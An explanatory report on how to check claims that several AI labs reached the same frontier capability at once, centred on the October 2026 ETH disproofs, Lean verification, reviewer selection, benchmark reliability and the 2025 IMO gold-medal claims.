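# Verifying claims that several AI labs have reached the same frontier capability within weeks

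## What a joint claim asserts and the four questions it raises

On Monday 26 October 2026, the rival AI labs OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It holds that even the best algorithm for a certain kind of logic puzzle needs a running time that grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Hundreds of studies in computer science and biology rely on it. Paturi is now helping to organise an outside review of both announcements because, as he told AFP, "a company's announcement cannot substitute for the community's assessment" (The Standard, 2026).

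A joint claim is an assertion, by the labs themselves or by people watching them, that two or more labs have reached the same capability at about the same time. The capability is usually a frontier capability, something that only the most advanced AI systems of the moment can do. Such claims have become frequent. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad within days of each other. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that on 24 November 2026, Beijing time, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs, about four hours apart, that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem.

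### Four questions behind one headline

Anyone who wants to know whether a joint claim is true has four things to find out:

1. Can each system do the thing?
2. Is it the same thing?
3. Did the labs get there independently of each other?
4. When did each lab get there?

Evidence that settles one of these questions can leave the others open. In October each lab published a paper together with a proof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in its formal language. A proof that passes is strong evidence of ability, but Lean verifies only the theorem as stated in the file, so somebody still has to check that it matches the theorem in the paper. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote a Lean proof of it over 11 days of largely autonomous work, according to Anthropic. A statement about algorithms and their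 running times is much harder to match. A month after the October announcements, no person had confirmed either proof, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

A joint claim also raises the question of whether the labs have reached the same capability. The two November proofs both arrive at VP ≠ VNP, but 张 noted that they share some ideas and diverge at key steps. The labs may therefore have proved the same theorem with systems of quite different ability. One model might have worked unaided from the theorem's statement while the other needed mathematicians to choose the approach, and the headline would be the same in both cases.

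Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both date their disproof of the exponential time hypothesis to 16 October, ten days before either announced it. Anthropic's paper appeared some hours after OpenAI's, but the order of publication is very weak evidence of the order of discovery. The 16 October dates come from the labs themselves.

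### Two meanings of "independent"

Reports on joint claims use the word "independent" in two unrelated senses. "Independent verification", or more plainly an outside check, is a test or review by someone other than the lab that makes the claim. Labs are called independent when neither lab's result depended on the other's results, data or methods, or on a flaw that both share.

Suppose labs A and B both announce a proof of the same theorem, and three professors with no ties to either lab check both proofs and find them correct. Later it emerges that B had trained its model on a draft of A's paper. The outside check was sound and both proofs are right, but B's result depended on A's. If A and B had instead worked in complete isolation and nobody outside had read either proof, the labs would have been independent of each other, but both proofs could still be wrong.

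The October case resembles that of the isolated labs, at least by the labs' own accounts. Anthropic's paper notes OpenAI's claim to have reached a similar result independently in the same period, as Tamindir reported, but there is no outside confirmation. A case from September 2026 shows that labs can also be only partly independent. OpenAI had announced the solution of a major mathematical problem, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had started the effort after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved one. He added that the two approaches "appear to be different". Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) also reported OpenAI's statement that it had not accessed the specific user data of Buckmaster and Alpöge, two mathematicians who had used its products. OpenAI could not rule out, however, that de-identified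 data derived from their usage had helped to improve its models.

These two links are not equally important. A lab that hears a rumour that a problem has been solved learns that the problem is within reach, which can help it decide where to spend its computing, but the rumour provides no method. Data from people working on the problem could provide one. OpenAI called that unlikely, and the difference in approach gives its view some support. Checking the proof for errors would not have tested either link.

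Outside checkers can be too close to a lab, so an outside check is worth more when the lab did not pick the checker. AGMAI, a mathematical advisory panel that OpenAI created, recommended that AI companies stop choosing individual people for priority access to results. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, which relayed a report in The Verge, the panel worried, among other things, that a company gains credibility from a reviewer's name before the reviewer has found anything, and that it could bias the selection by deciding who gets to look.

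### One success and a capability

A capability is about what a system will do the next time somebody asks, so a single success is weak evidence for it. A mathematical proof is different, because one correct argument is enough no matter how many attempts failed before it. To state a capability, a lab has to name the task, the system's success rate, the time and computing it may use, and how much help people give it.

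Anthropic's account of some work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, includes much of this, covering the computing, the human help and a failed first session. An unreleased research version of Claude found a new lower bound over two sessions, using 31 million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude came up with and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which went much deeper.

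This story does not support a success rate of one in two. Sumner asked for the hypothesis and the model returned a bound, so nobody had fixed beforehand what would count as success. The story also leaves out any other problems the lab's staff tried and dropped. And the model was an internal system, meaning a model or group of agents that people outside the lab cannot use, so no outsider could repeat the sessions and count the successes.

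The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, a sceptical essay on an earlier mathematical result from an internal model, asked why many more problems were not falling if AI was only a step or two from doing mathematics unaided. That objection has weakened somewhat, since by late November 2026 proofs were coming "fast and furious", with Google joining in, as Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his weekly newsletter, *AI #196*. But the essay was right to focus on how often models succeed. A long list of solved problems is better evidence than one, but working out a success rate also requires a list of the problems on which the models failed. OpenAI's advisory panel seems to have had something similar in mind when it asked companies to publish how they select their tasks.

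Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a more complete statement that included the tasks, the time taken and the amount of human help (Clark, 2026). The tasks required getting a four-legged robot to do various things. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do them at all, and people working with the model's help needed 181 minutes for the whole set. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, acting autonomously, finished all but one in 9 minutes and 35 seconds. It failed to put a ball back in its starting position, which people had also found hard. A capability claim would also need to include how often the model succeeds when the same test is run many times, and on other robots.

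The success rate affects what a capability claim means. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems it did not build, charts the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. The chart has to fix a probability of success, generally 50% or 80%. Two labs could both claim "day-long tasks" and mean different things, one a 50% success rate and the other 80%.

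The kind of task also matters. Benchmarks compare models by scoring them on a fixed set of tasks. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that they favour cut-and-dried tasks, because a machine has to be able to mark the answers. Using data from OpenAI and Google about work inside the two companies, he found that the length of real research task OpenAI's systems could handle at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts from METR's chart had implied. The labs collected those data themselves and the period is short, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Anthropic had not published data in comparable detail, so Naam used little or none from it. That omission is serious for a joint claim about research ability, because only two of the three companies have supplied data to compare.

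Even on a single benchmark, a model's score depends partly on the test conditions. One condition is the harness, the software around the model during a test, including its prompts, memory, tools and settings. Another is elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance. A lab that spends weeks on elicitation for its own model and an afternoon on a rival's may wrongly conclude that its own model is ahead. A model's failure under a poor harness is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

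This is one reason to involve a third-party evaluator, an organisation that, like METR, tests AI systems it did not build. Epoch AI, a research institute, ran the best model it had tested from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of very hard science questions. It compared its scores with the published ones, nearly all of which the developers had reported themselves. OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. The figures for xAI's Grok 4 were 87.5% and 87%. Chance could explain all eight differences, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare, though its analysis covered only this benchmark.

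That is reassuring about the honesty of the scores, but it does not show whether a model had already seen the questions, since a model that had memorised the answers would score as well in Epoch's tests as in its maker's. If two labs had both trained on the same leaked questions, an outside check of this type would confirm both scores without revealing the leak. The remedy is a sealed test set, meaning problems that no lab has seen before the test.

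### Turning a vague claim into a testable one

Some claims are too vague to examine this way. When asked about OpenAI's progress towards an automated research intern, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, told The Information (*Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*) that he would choose GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time, over a human research intern for most tasks. Altman had set the goal of an automated intern in October 2025, in a post cited in *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He aimed to have it by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

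Brown's remark may well describe his preferences accurately. But "most tasks" could mean most of the tasks he hands out, and the remark doesn't specify how good the work must be or how much of his own time he would spend steering the model. If a researcher at a rival lab said the same thing, the result would be a joint claim that no evidence could refute.

A testable version might read as follows, with figures invented for illustration. Outside researchers write 100 secret research tasks, each of which takes an intern two or three days. GPT-5.6 attempts every task in a published harness, with at most 24 hours and $500 of computing per task, and no human help after the written brief. Interns get the same briefs. Graders who do not know which work came from the model accept at least 80% of its results, and at least as large a share as they accept from the interns.

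A second lab can run its own model on the same tasks under the same limits, so the two results can be compared. But the rewritten claim doesn't test whether a model can learn over the months or notice when a task is the wrong one to do, as an intern does. A lab that passed the test would therefore have demonstrated a narrower capability than Brown's remark suggests.

### Why it matters how many labs have a capability

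Security planning depends heavily on how many labs have a capability. In early December 2026, three US government bodies (the Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum attacks. Zvi reported both statements in *AI #197* and added that new AI capabilities could have far worse consequences if American firms' closed models did not have a large lead.

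If only one lab can break a widely used protection, strict limits on access at that lab give everyone else time to replace the protection. If three labs can do it, limits at one of them add very little time, and if an outside group has copied the method, there may be no time left. The date of the first success also matters, because defenders have been exposed since then rather than since the announcement.

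Regulators can contain a capability that only one company has with an order to that company, but they need a general rule if several companies share it. For forecasters, it matters a lot whether the labs reached the capability independently. If they did, the result more likely came from methods and computing power that other labs also have, so forecasters should expect more labs to reach it soon. That inference is much weaker if the second lab borrowed from the first.

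Agreements to slow down are perhaps the hardest case, because each party has to believe something about the others. Zvi reported that in November 2026 OpenAI published figures for how the perplexity of its base models had improved over time, called on other labs to do the same, and proposed the measure as a tool for pacing development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. If labs could trust each other's figures, sharing them would give each lab better evidence about the others than rumour does. In September, a rumour about Anthropic was enough for OpenAI to start its attempt on a major mathematical problem.

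## Checking a published result: the October 2026 proofs on the exponential time hypothesis

The October disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) should be among the easier joint claims to check. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a paper and a Lean proof, so a sceptic doesn't need access to either model. Checking has still been slow, partly because few people can follow the argument and partly because the two labs' evidence has different gaps.

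### What a refutation has to show

ETH is about a type of puzzle known as 3-SAT. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) describes it in terms of on/off switches and a list of rules, each mentioning at most three switches. The question is whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Here is a tiny puzzle with three switches:

- Switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on.
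- Switch 1 is off, or switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is off.
- Switch 2 is on, or switch 3 is on.

Three switches have eight possible settings. The top rule excludes one of them (1 off, 2 on, 3 off), the middle rule excludes another (all three on), and the bottom rule excludes the two in which switches 2 and 3 are both off. The remaining four settings satisfy every rule, so this puzzle has a solution.

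Trying every setting works for three switches, but each extra switch doubles the work. A puzzle with 100 switches has about $10^{30}$ settings, too many for any computer to try. ETH limits how much a cleverer method can help. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow defines it as the claim that there is a constant $c$ greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time $2^{cn}$, where $n$ is the number of switches.

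ETH still allows algorithms that are far faster than trying every combination. For 100 switches, an algorithm that took $1.3^n$ steps would need about 250 billion steps instead of about $10^{30}$. But $1.3^n$ is about $2^{0.38n}$, so ETH could still be true with a $c$ of 0.38 or less.

To refute ETH, a proof has to rule out every $c$, however small. It can use either a separate algorithm for each $c$ or a single algorithm whose exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of $n$ as the puzzles grow. Separate algorithms are enough to refute the original hypothesis, but refuting a version called uniform ETH takes a single algorithm, as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains.

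Both labs claim a single algorithm with running time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, where the $O$ stands for an unspecified constant multiplier. The fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ falls towards zero as $n$ grows, so the running time eventually drops below $2^{cn}$ for every fixed $c > 0$. The fraction falls extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant ignored, it is about 0.13 for a puzzle with $2^{10{,}000}$ switches and 0.02 for one with $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$.

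According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of this family gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables (the switches of the puzzle), at least in a simplified model of their running time. That number has about 1,800 digits, so nobody can test the claim by running the algorithm and timing it. Rerunning a benchmark can settle a disputed score, but here the proofs are the only evidence for the speed.

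A correct refutation would also have narrower consequences than some of the coverage suggests. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* warned that the discovery might one day threaten encryption. Fortnow pointed out that OpenAI's algorithm gives no new result even for the travelling salesman problem, because converting that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for problems whose solution must be a connected part of a network. For a network of $n$ points, a natural conversion needs on the order of $n \log n$ variables. With that many variables, the claimed running time has an exponent of roughly $n\sqrt{\log n}\,\log\log n$, so the algorithm would be slower than trying all $2^n$ subsets of the points.

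### What Lean checks and where it stops

According to Novaknown, both labs told the journal Science that Lean had formally verified their results. To put a theorem like this into Lean, someone first has to define what a 3-SAT puzzle is, when a setting obeys the rules, what counts as an algorithm, and how to count its steps. They then state the theorem using those definitions and supply a proof in small steps. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, earlier steps and a few axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof.

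An author can weaken this guarantee in two well-known ways, by leaving the placeholder "sorry" where a piece of the proof is missing or by adding extra axioms. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude's proof does neither, since it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Mintpath advertises its public package *p-neq-np-lean* as a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP. The package has no placeholders, but it adds two axioms, which its author describes as classical results with published proofs. If either axiom differs slightly from the classical result and is false, the proof establishes nothing. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so checking for added ones takes a minute.

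Bad definitions are harder to catch. Suppose a Lean file states the refutation of ETH as "for every number of switches, there is a program that quickly solves all puzzles of that size." This is trivially true, though it sounds right. There are only finitely many puzzles with, say, 50 switches, so a program could contain a table of all the answers, and the definition doesn't count the time it would take to fill in the table. With the quantifiers in the correct order, the statement is that a single program is fast for every number of switches. Lean would accept a valid proof of either statement, and only a reader who knows what ETH means would notice that the first doesn't refute it.

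A lab can make this reader's job much shorter. When OpenAI released ten mathematical results in August 2026, it included a file that lists the main theorems, where each one is in the code and which axioms it uses. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that this leaves twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. The file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", so at that point the reading had been left to AI agents.

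Mismatches between prose and Lean do seem to happen. Elbadil's Arabic news report *معايير الرياضيات تتجاوز حلول الذكاء الاصطناعي الحالية* describes a paper that found two contradictions between the plain-language explanation and the final code in OpenAI's much larger release of early October. The report gives little detail, so it is hard to tell how serious the contradictions were.

For ETH, the definition of running time also matters, because a program can be much slower on one kind of computer than on another. Proofs about algorithms often use a simplified computer such as a Turing machine, which moves along a tape one cell at a time, whereas an ordinary computer can jump to any place in its memory. Novaknown reports that both labs' Lean proofs measure time on a theoretical model of this sort, while both papers state running times for a model of an ordinary computer.

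This difference is less worrying for the headline claim than it sounds. Moving a program from one standard model to another typically does no worse than roughly square its running time, which turns $2^{cn}$ into $2^{2cn}$. A refutation that works for every $c > 0$ still works after every exponent has doubled, so ETH would be false on both machines even if the exact running time changed.

### The gaps in each lab's package

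OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than its paper does. The Lean proof establishes a running time of $2^{O(n (\log\log n)^2/\sqrt{\log n})}$, with $\log\log n$ squared, according to Novaknown, which cites OpenAI's description of the file. Fortnow noticed the difference within two days of the announcement, and Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* also reported it.

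The extra factor makes the algorithm slower, but its running time still contradicts the hypothesis. For $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ switches the fraction is about 0.4 instead of 0.02, and it falls to 0.07 at $2^{100{,}000{,}000}$ and still goes to zero. So Lean supports OpenAI's claim that ETH is false, and the sharper running time depends on the paper's argument alone.

Anthropic's Lean proof covers the main theorem of its paper, but the check that the two match is weak because AI models did it. The paper describes the Lean proof as "written by AI models and reviewed by other instances of the same models". Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that a reader could check it, and acknowledged that no person was known to have done so.

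If a model misinterprets a definition when it writes the Lean file, another copy checking the file is fairly likely to make the same mistake. Such mistakes matter much less in the steps of the proof, because Lean checks those independently of the model. OpenAI did not name anyone who had compared its Lean statement with its paper.

Volunteers have since done part of this work. Totó Busnello read both labs' formal statements by hand, but says he did not compare them with the papers. On the day of the announcements, Carlos Toledo, who writes his tools with Claude, pointed out that the step between the two models of a computer was informal. On 6 November he reported machine checks that close this gap for both labs, and a checked running time on the ordinary-computer model.

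Toledo also published a useful list of what remains. Some of the connecting steps are still in prose. The proofs he checked are modified copies of the labs' files. Claude agents wrote the connecting proof, and another agent approved the library code that proof uses, which Toledo does not count as approval by a person. Somebody still has to judge by eye whether the labs' formal definition of ETH matches the textbook one, a step he calls "a reading, not a theorem".

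That last item matters most, and it should also be among the easiest to settle, since the formal statement is short and thousands of people know the textbook definition. As far as Novaknown could establish, no specialist had publicly confirmed the match for either lab by the end of November. Busnello's reading makes a crude error such as the lookup table less likely, but subtler errors are still possible, for instance in how the file measures the size of a puzzle.

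### The human review

OpenAI's 26 October announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, covered results in harmonic analysis and quantum physics as well as the exponential time hypothesis. OpenAI called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data". To help scientists understand them, it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to study the results.

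For its ETH proof, OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams of MIT, who brought in Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis. The three signed no non-disclosure agreement and took no payment, Novaknown reports, citing Science. Anthropic appointed no outside reviewers. OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable", and a team spent the ten days before the announcement rewriting it, which gave the reviewers a more readable text to check.

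The choice of reviewers was better than it might look, because any biases they have at least point in opposite directions. Impagliazzo and Paturi have a large stake in ETH being a sensible conjecture, while Williams had publicly doubted it for years. He told AFP that he felt vindicated, in an interview The Standard published as *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

They began with a disclaimer: "Our involvement should not be taken as certification of the claim." By 28 November they had issued no report and set no date for one. They had proposed a virtual meeting before the end of the year and were asking other researchers what form it should take. A conference was possible in 2027. Impagliazzo had told Science that the result was "not 100% certain".

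Much of the field began relying on the result before reviewers had finished checking it. Two days after the announcements, Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was "toast". His co-blogger Bill Gasarch was more careful. A 1 November post listed by Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) opens by explicitly assuming that both labs' proofs are correct. By late November, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, were treating ETH as false and proposing to rebuild the field on a weaker assumption. They show that this assumption is equivalent to ruling out algorithms that run in time $2^{n^{0.99}}$, or with any other exponent below 1 in place of 0.99. Such algorithms would be far faster than anything either lab claims.

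None of this amounts to verification, because researchers can build on a theorem without reading its proof. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) does this sensibly. It studies the problem of turning a network into separate, fully connected clusters with a limited number of changes. The main theorem converts any 3-SAT algorithm, however fast or slow, into an algorithm for this problem, so it would hold even if ETH turned out to be true. Only the conclusion that the problem has a subexponential algorithm depends on the refutation of ETH.

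New proofs are better evidence. Fortnow reported that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simplified versions within two days. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a third, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. It is 18 pages long, and Mazor and Pass call it elementary and self-contained. They used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore constructions, but say the main ideas are their own.

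This seems to conflict with the report, from the same day, that no person had confirmed either lab's proof, but both can be right. Mazor and Pass's proof supports the theorem that ETH is false, and a specialist can read its 18 elementary pages much more easily than either lab's paper. Even if their proof is correct, the labs' papers might still contain a mistake. Anyone who only wants to know whether ETH is false can now be nearly certain. Confirming that each lab's model proved it requires checking what each model produced, and the two Lean files are stronger evidence for that than the new proof.

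Complexity theorists have reason to be patient. In 2015 László Babai announced a much faster algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure, and Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it 14 months later. Babai repaired the error within days. A Lean version of the proof would very probably have exposed the error at the start, but there wasn't one.

### Who should pick the reviewers

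GeekWeek reported that academics have criticized OpenAI for recruiting its own reviewers. One worry is that a reviewer's name lends a company credibility too early.

AGMAI, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, gives detailed advice on how labs should release such results. It is independent, though easy to mistake for OpenAI's own panel. According to its website, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to form their own group and invite others. Its nine members are unpaid and offer advice to any AI company. The mathematician Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, added that they had signed nothing limiting what they may say in public, apart from obvious confidentiality requirements.

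He doesn't expect this to protect the group completely. El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* quotes him as saying it would be very naive to think AI labs won't try to bend whatever the group says to suit their publicity.

The group surveyed mathematicians, received more than 600 replies, and set out its advice in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). It starts by asking labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. Since it expects them to carry on, it also recommends how to release the results. If a mathematician fully understands a proof, the ordinary route applies: a preprint, peer review and talks. For proofs that nobody understands yet, the lab should do the following:

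- search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model found them by itself;
- deposit the result in a repository that no AI lab controls;
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- formalise the proof as far as possible, and state clearly what remains informal;
- document how the AI came to work on the problem.

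A lab that releases many results at once should also report how it chose the problems and how many similarly hard problems its models failed to solve. It should help pay for the work of understanding the proofs but should not direct that work.

The shepherds fit these principles only partly. OpenAI chose the person who then chose the others, which is a form of direction. But the shepherds are discussing the proofs on a public blog and asking the community how to proceed, so OpenAI doesn't control what happens next.

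There is also a good case for recruiting experts, because very few people can judge a long proof in complexity theory. They are busy, and without an invitation they may take months to look at one. OpenAI recruited mathematicians in May 2026, when an internal model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. It sent them the proof privately, and they wrote a 19-page companion paper. One of them, Will Sawin, later put a definite number on the improvement, which the model had only shown to exist. Experts said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the result would have been less convincing if people had not cleaned up the model's work.

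Hand-picking reviewers does the most damage while a proof is private, because nobody else can object. That was a concern in May. In October anyone could download both papers, and the people who found or closed gaps in the Lean proofs were volunteers whom neither lab had chosen. The shepherds' endorsement, if it comes, will therefore matter less, and so will any bias in how OpenAI selected them.

### When the output is right and the claim is false

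A proof can pass every check described so far and still support a false announcement. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) reports that GPT-5 had found solutions that already existed in the literature, and that Weil took the post down after rivals, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, mocked the claim.

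Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of Erdős's problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Live in the Future (2026). "Open" in a list like his means only that the person keeping it doesn't know of a solution. Nobody is paid to keep track of most of the hundreds of problems Erdős posed.

The solutions were correct. If someone had translated all ten into Lean, the files would presumably have passed, and three professors would have found no errors. But the claim that the problems were "previously unsolved" was false, and checking it requires a literature search. It would have been true to say that GPT-5 could find forgotten solutions that an expert had missed, which is a valuable ability in a research assistant but different from solving open problems.

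If a second lab had announced the same ten solutions that week, outside checkers could have confirmed both sets and the joint claim would still have been wrong. This is much less likely with ETH, because the people who proposed the hypothesis are reviewing its disproof and would almost certainly have heard of an earlier one. A source for one of the main ideas might still turn up in the literature, which would change how much of the work can be credited to each model.

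Bloom, who exposed the previous claim, signed the companion paper in May. This is the best evidence that the unit-distance result was different, because his endorsement is more convincing than one from a reviewer with no record of rejecting claims.

### What a correct proof doesn't tell you

If specialists confirm both October proofs, their confirmation will show that each model produced a correct argument at least once, but not how often each model fails, what the argument cost to produce, or how much people helped.

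The number of attempts is the hardest of these to find out. OpenAI said that it spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten results it released in August, at the token prices of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, remarked that it gave no figure for the problems on which it had spent the same amount without success. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI saying that the company had tried other major problems and failed to solve them, and had not spent much on any of them.

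The missing number of attempted problems changes the claim a great deal. If each attempt cost $2,000 and OpenAI tried 12 problems to get ten solutions, the model solved 83% of them at $2,400 per solution. If it tried 200, the model solved 5% at $40,000 per solution. The ten published proofs would be the same either way, so two labs could announce the same theorem on the same day with success rates and costs this far apart.

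OpenAI's early October release does not help much with the other items on AGMAI's list either. Elbadil's report says that 42% of the proofs had no formal version and only ten of the 719 manuscripts came with the model's reasoning. AGMAI declined to grade the release and left that to mathematicians in general.

For its result on the exponential time hypothesis, Anthropic says that its model found the algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. That is less than half as many tokens as Claude used for its bound related to the Riemann hypothesis. But the token count may cover only the successful run, and outsiders cannot tell how many runs came before it or how many other conjectures the lab tried that week.

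The phrase "no human input" also overlooks the prompt, which a person wrote. When experts discussed the unit-distance result in May, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested that people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. A prompt that asks a model to disprove a conjecture steers it away from that mistake. If Anthropic's prompt was neutral about whether ETH is true and OpenAI's asked for a faster algorithm, then Anthropic's model did more without human help, even though both labs reached the same running time. Publishing the two prompts would show whether that happened.

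## Contests and public demonstrations

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose which problem to attempt, how long to keep trying and when to announce the result. In a contest, the organisers make most of those decisions. They write new problems, hand them out on a fixed day and decide how to mark the answers before seeing any. Human contestants sit the same paper, so outsiders can compare a machine's score with theirs.

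Labs have most often used the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, for this purpose. Contestants get six problems over two days, with 4.5 hours each day. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42.

vEnhance (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, describes the marking from the inside, having helped with it in both years. Markers from the host country, called coordinators, start by solving the problem themselves. They then write a scheme that fixes how many points each kind of partial progress earns, which took most of a day for one problem in 2024. After the exam they read the scripts and meet the leader of each national team, who argues for the students while the coordinators try to treat every country alike. The scheme stays confidential. A marker without it can still recognise a complete proof, but has no reliable way to decide whether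 a small gap costs one point or five.

A lab's points score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is more informative than its medal, because the medal depends on how that year's contestants did. Myers (2026), in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, quotes the rule that no more than half of the contestants get a medal unless two thirds of the jury agree, and that gold, silver and bronze are awarded in a ratio of about 1:2:3. Gold therefore goes to roughly one contestant in twelve, however easy or hard the paper was. The boundary for gold was 35 points in 2025 and 29 in 2026, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

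### The two gold medals of July 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported 35 points. Both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and got nothing for problem 6.

OpenAI's experimental model worked for two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or the internet, according to Scientific American. Google entered an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode that follows many lines of reasoning at once. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it wrote its proofs in ordinary language "within the 4.5-hour competition time limit". They don't make clear whether that limit covered each day's paper or both together. In a discussion among Lean users started by Jiang (2025), *openai claiming gold medal results*, one reader took this to mean that Gemini had used half of OpenAI's time.

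Even a strict time limit restricts an AI system much less than it restricts a student. If a lab runs 1,000 copies of a model for 4.5 hours, it gets 4,500 hours of work. Labs often have a model write many solutions and then select the strongest, which Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* compares to several students working separately and handing in only the best answer. A model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts will solve it at least once in 30 attempts about 96% of the time, although it must also identify the correct one.

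The two labs also prepared differently. Google gave its model extra training in theorem-proving, access to a curated collection of good solutions, and general hints on olympiad problems. OpenAI claimed that its model was not specific to the IMO and used only general-purpose techniques, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. However, Noam Brown of OpenAI said in a post quoted in the Lean users' discussion that the company had collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data.

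Google submitted its answers to the IMO's coordinators, who marked them by the same criteria as the students' answers, according to Luong and Lockhart. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. OpenAI chose three former medallists to mark its answers, much as it later recruited reviewers for its ETH proof.

The choice of marker mattered more than usual because 35 was exactly the gold boundary. Losing one point for a gap would have turned either result into a silver. vEnhance, who coordinated problem 3, recalls that several team leaders needed convincing that its marking scheme was really so strict.

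Both labs published their proofs, so anyone could mark them again. A commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* went through both labs' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected them all to get full marks, though much of OpenAI's proof of problem 4 repeated itself without making progress.

Two people who marked students' scripts that year objected to the phrase "officially graded". *IMO 2025* (2025), by one of them, says that employees of an AI company approached graders with laptops at the closing dinner and asked them to mark solutions on the spot. *A brief perspective*, by the other, a coordinator, explains that such marking lacks, among other things, the confidential marking scheme and the discussions between coordinators that keep marks consistent. Neither account names the company. There were also no formal rules for AI entries. Dolinar's confirmation is good evidence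 that Google's score was based on more than informal marking at a dinner, but Google's announcement gives only the grading criteria, not the procedure.

Dolinar said the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing used, any human involvement and whether the results could be reproduced. The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025) printed his statement in its coverage of OpenAI's announcement, but the limits apply to Google as well. Google acknowledges in a note at the end of its post that the IMO checked the answers and did not validate the system, process or model behind them. Official marking therefore gave Google better evidence that its proofs were right, but it did not show how either lab had produced its proofs.

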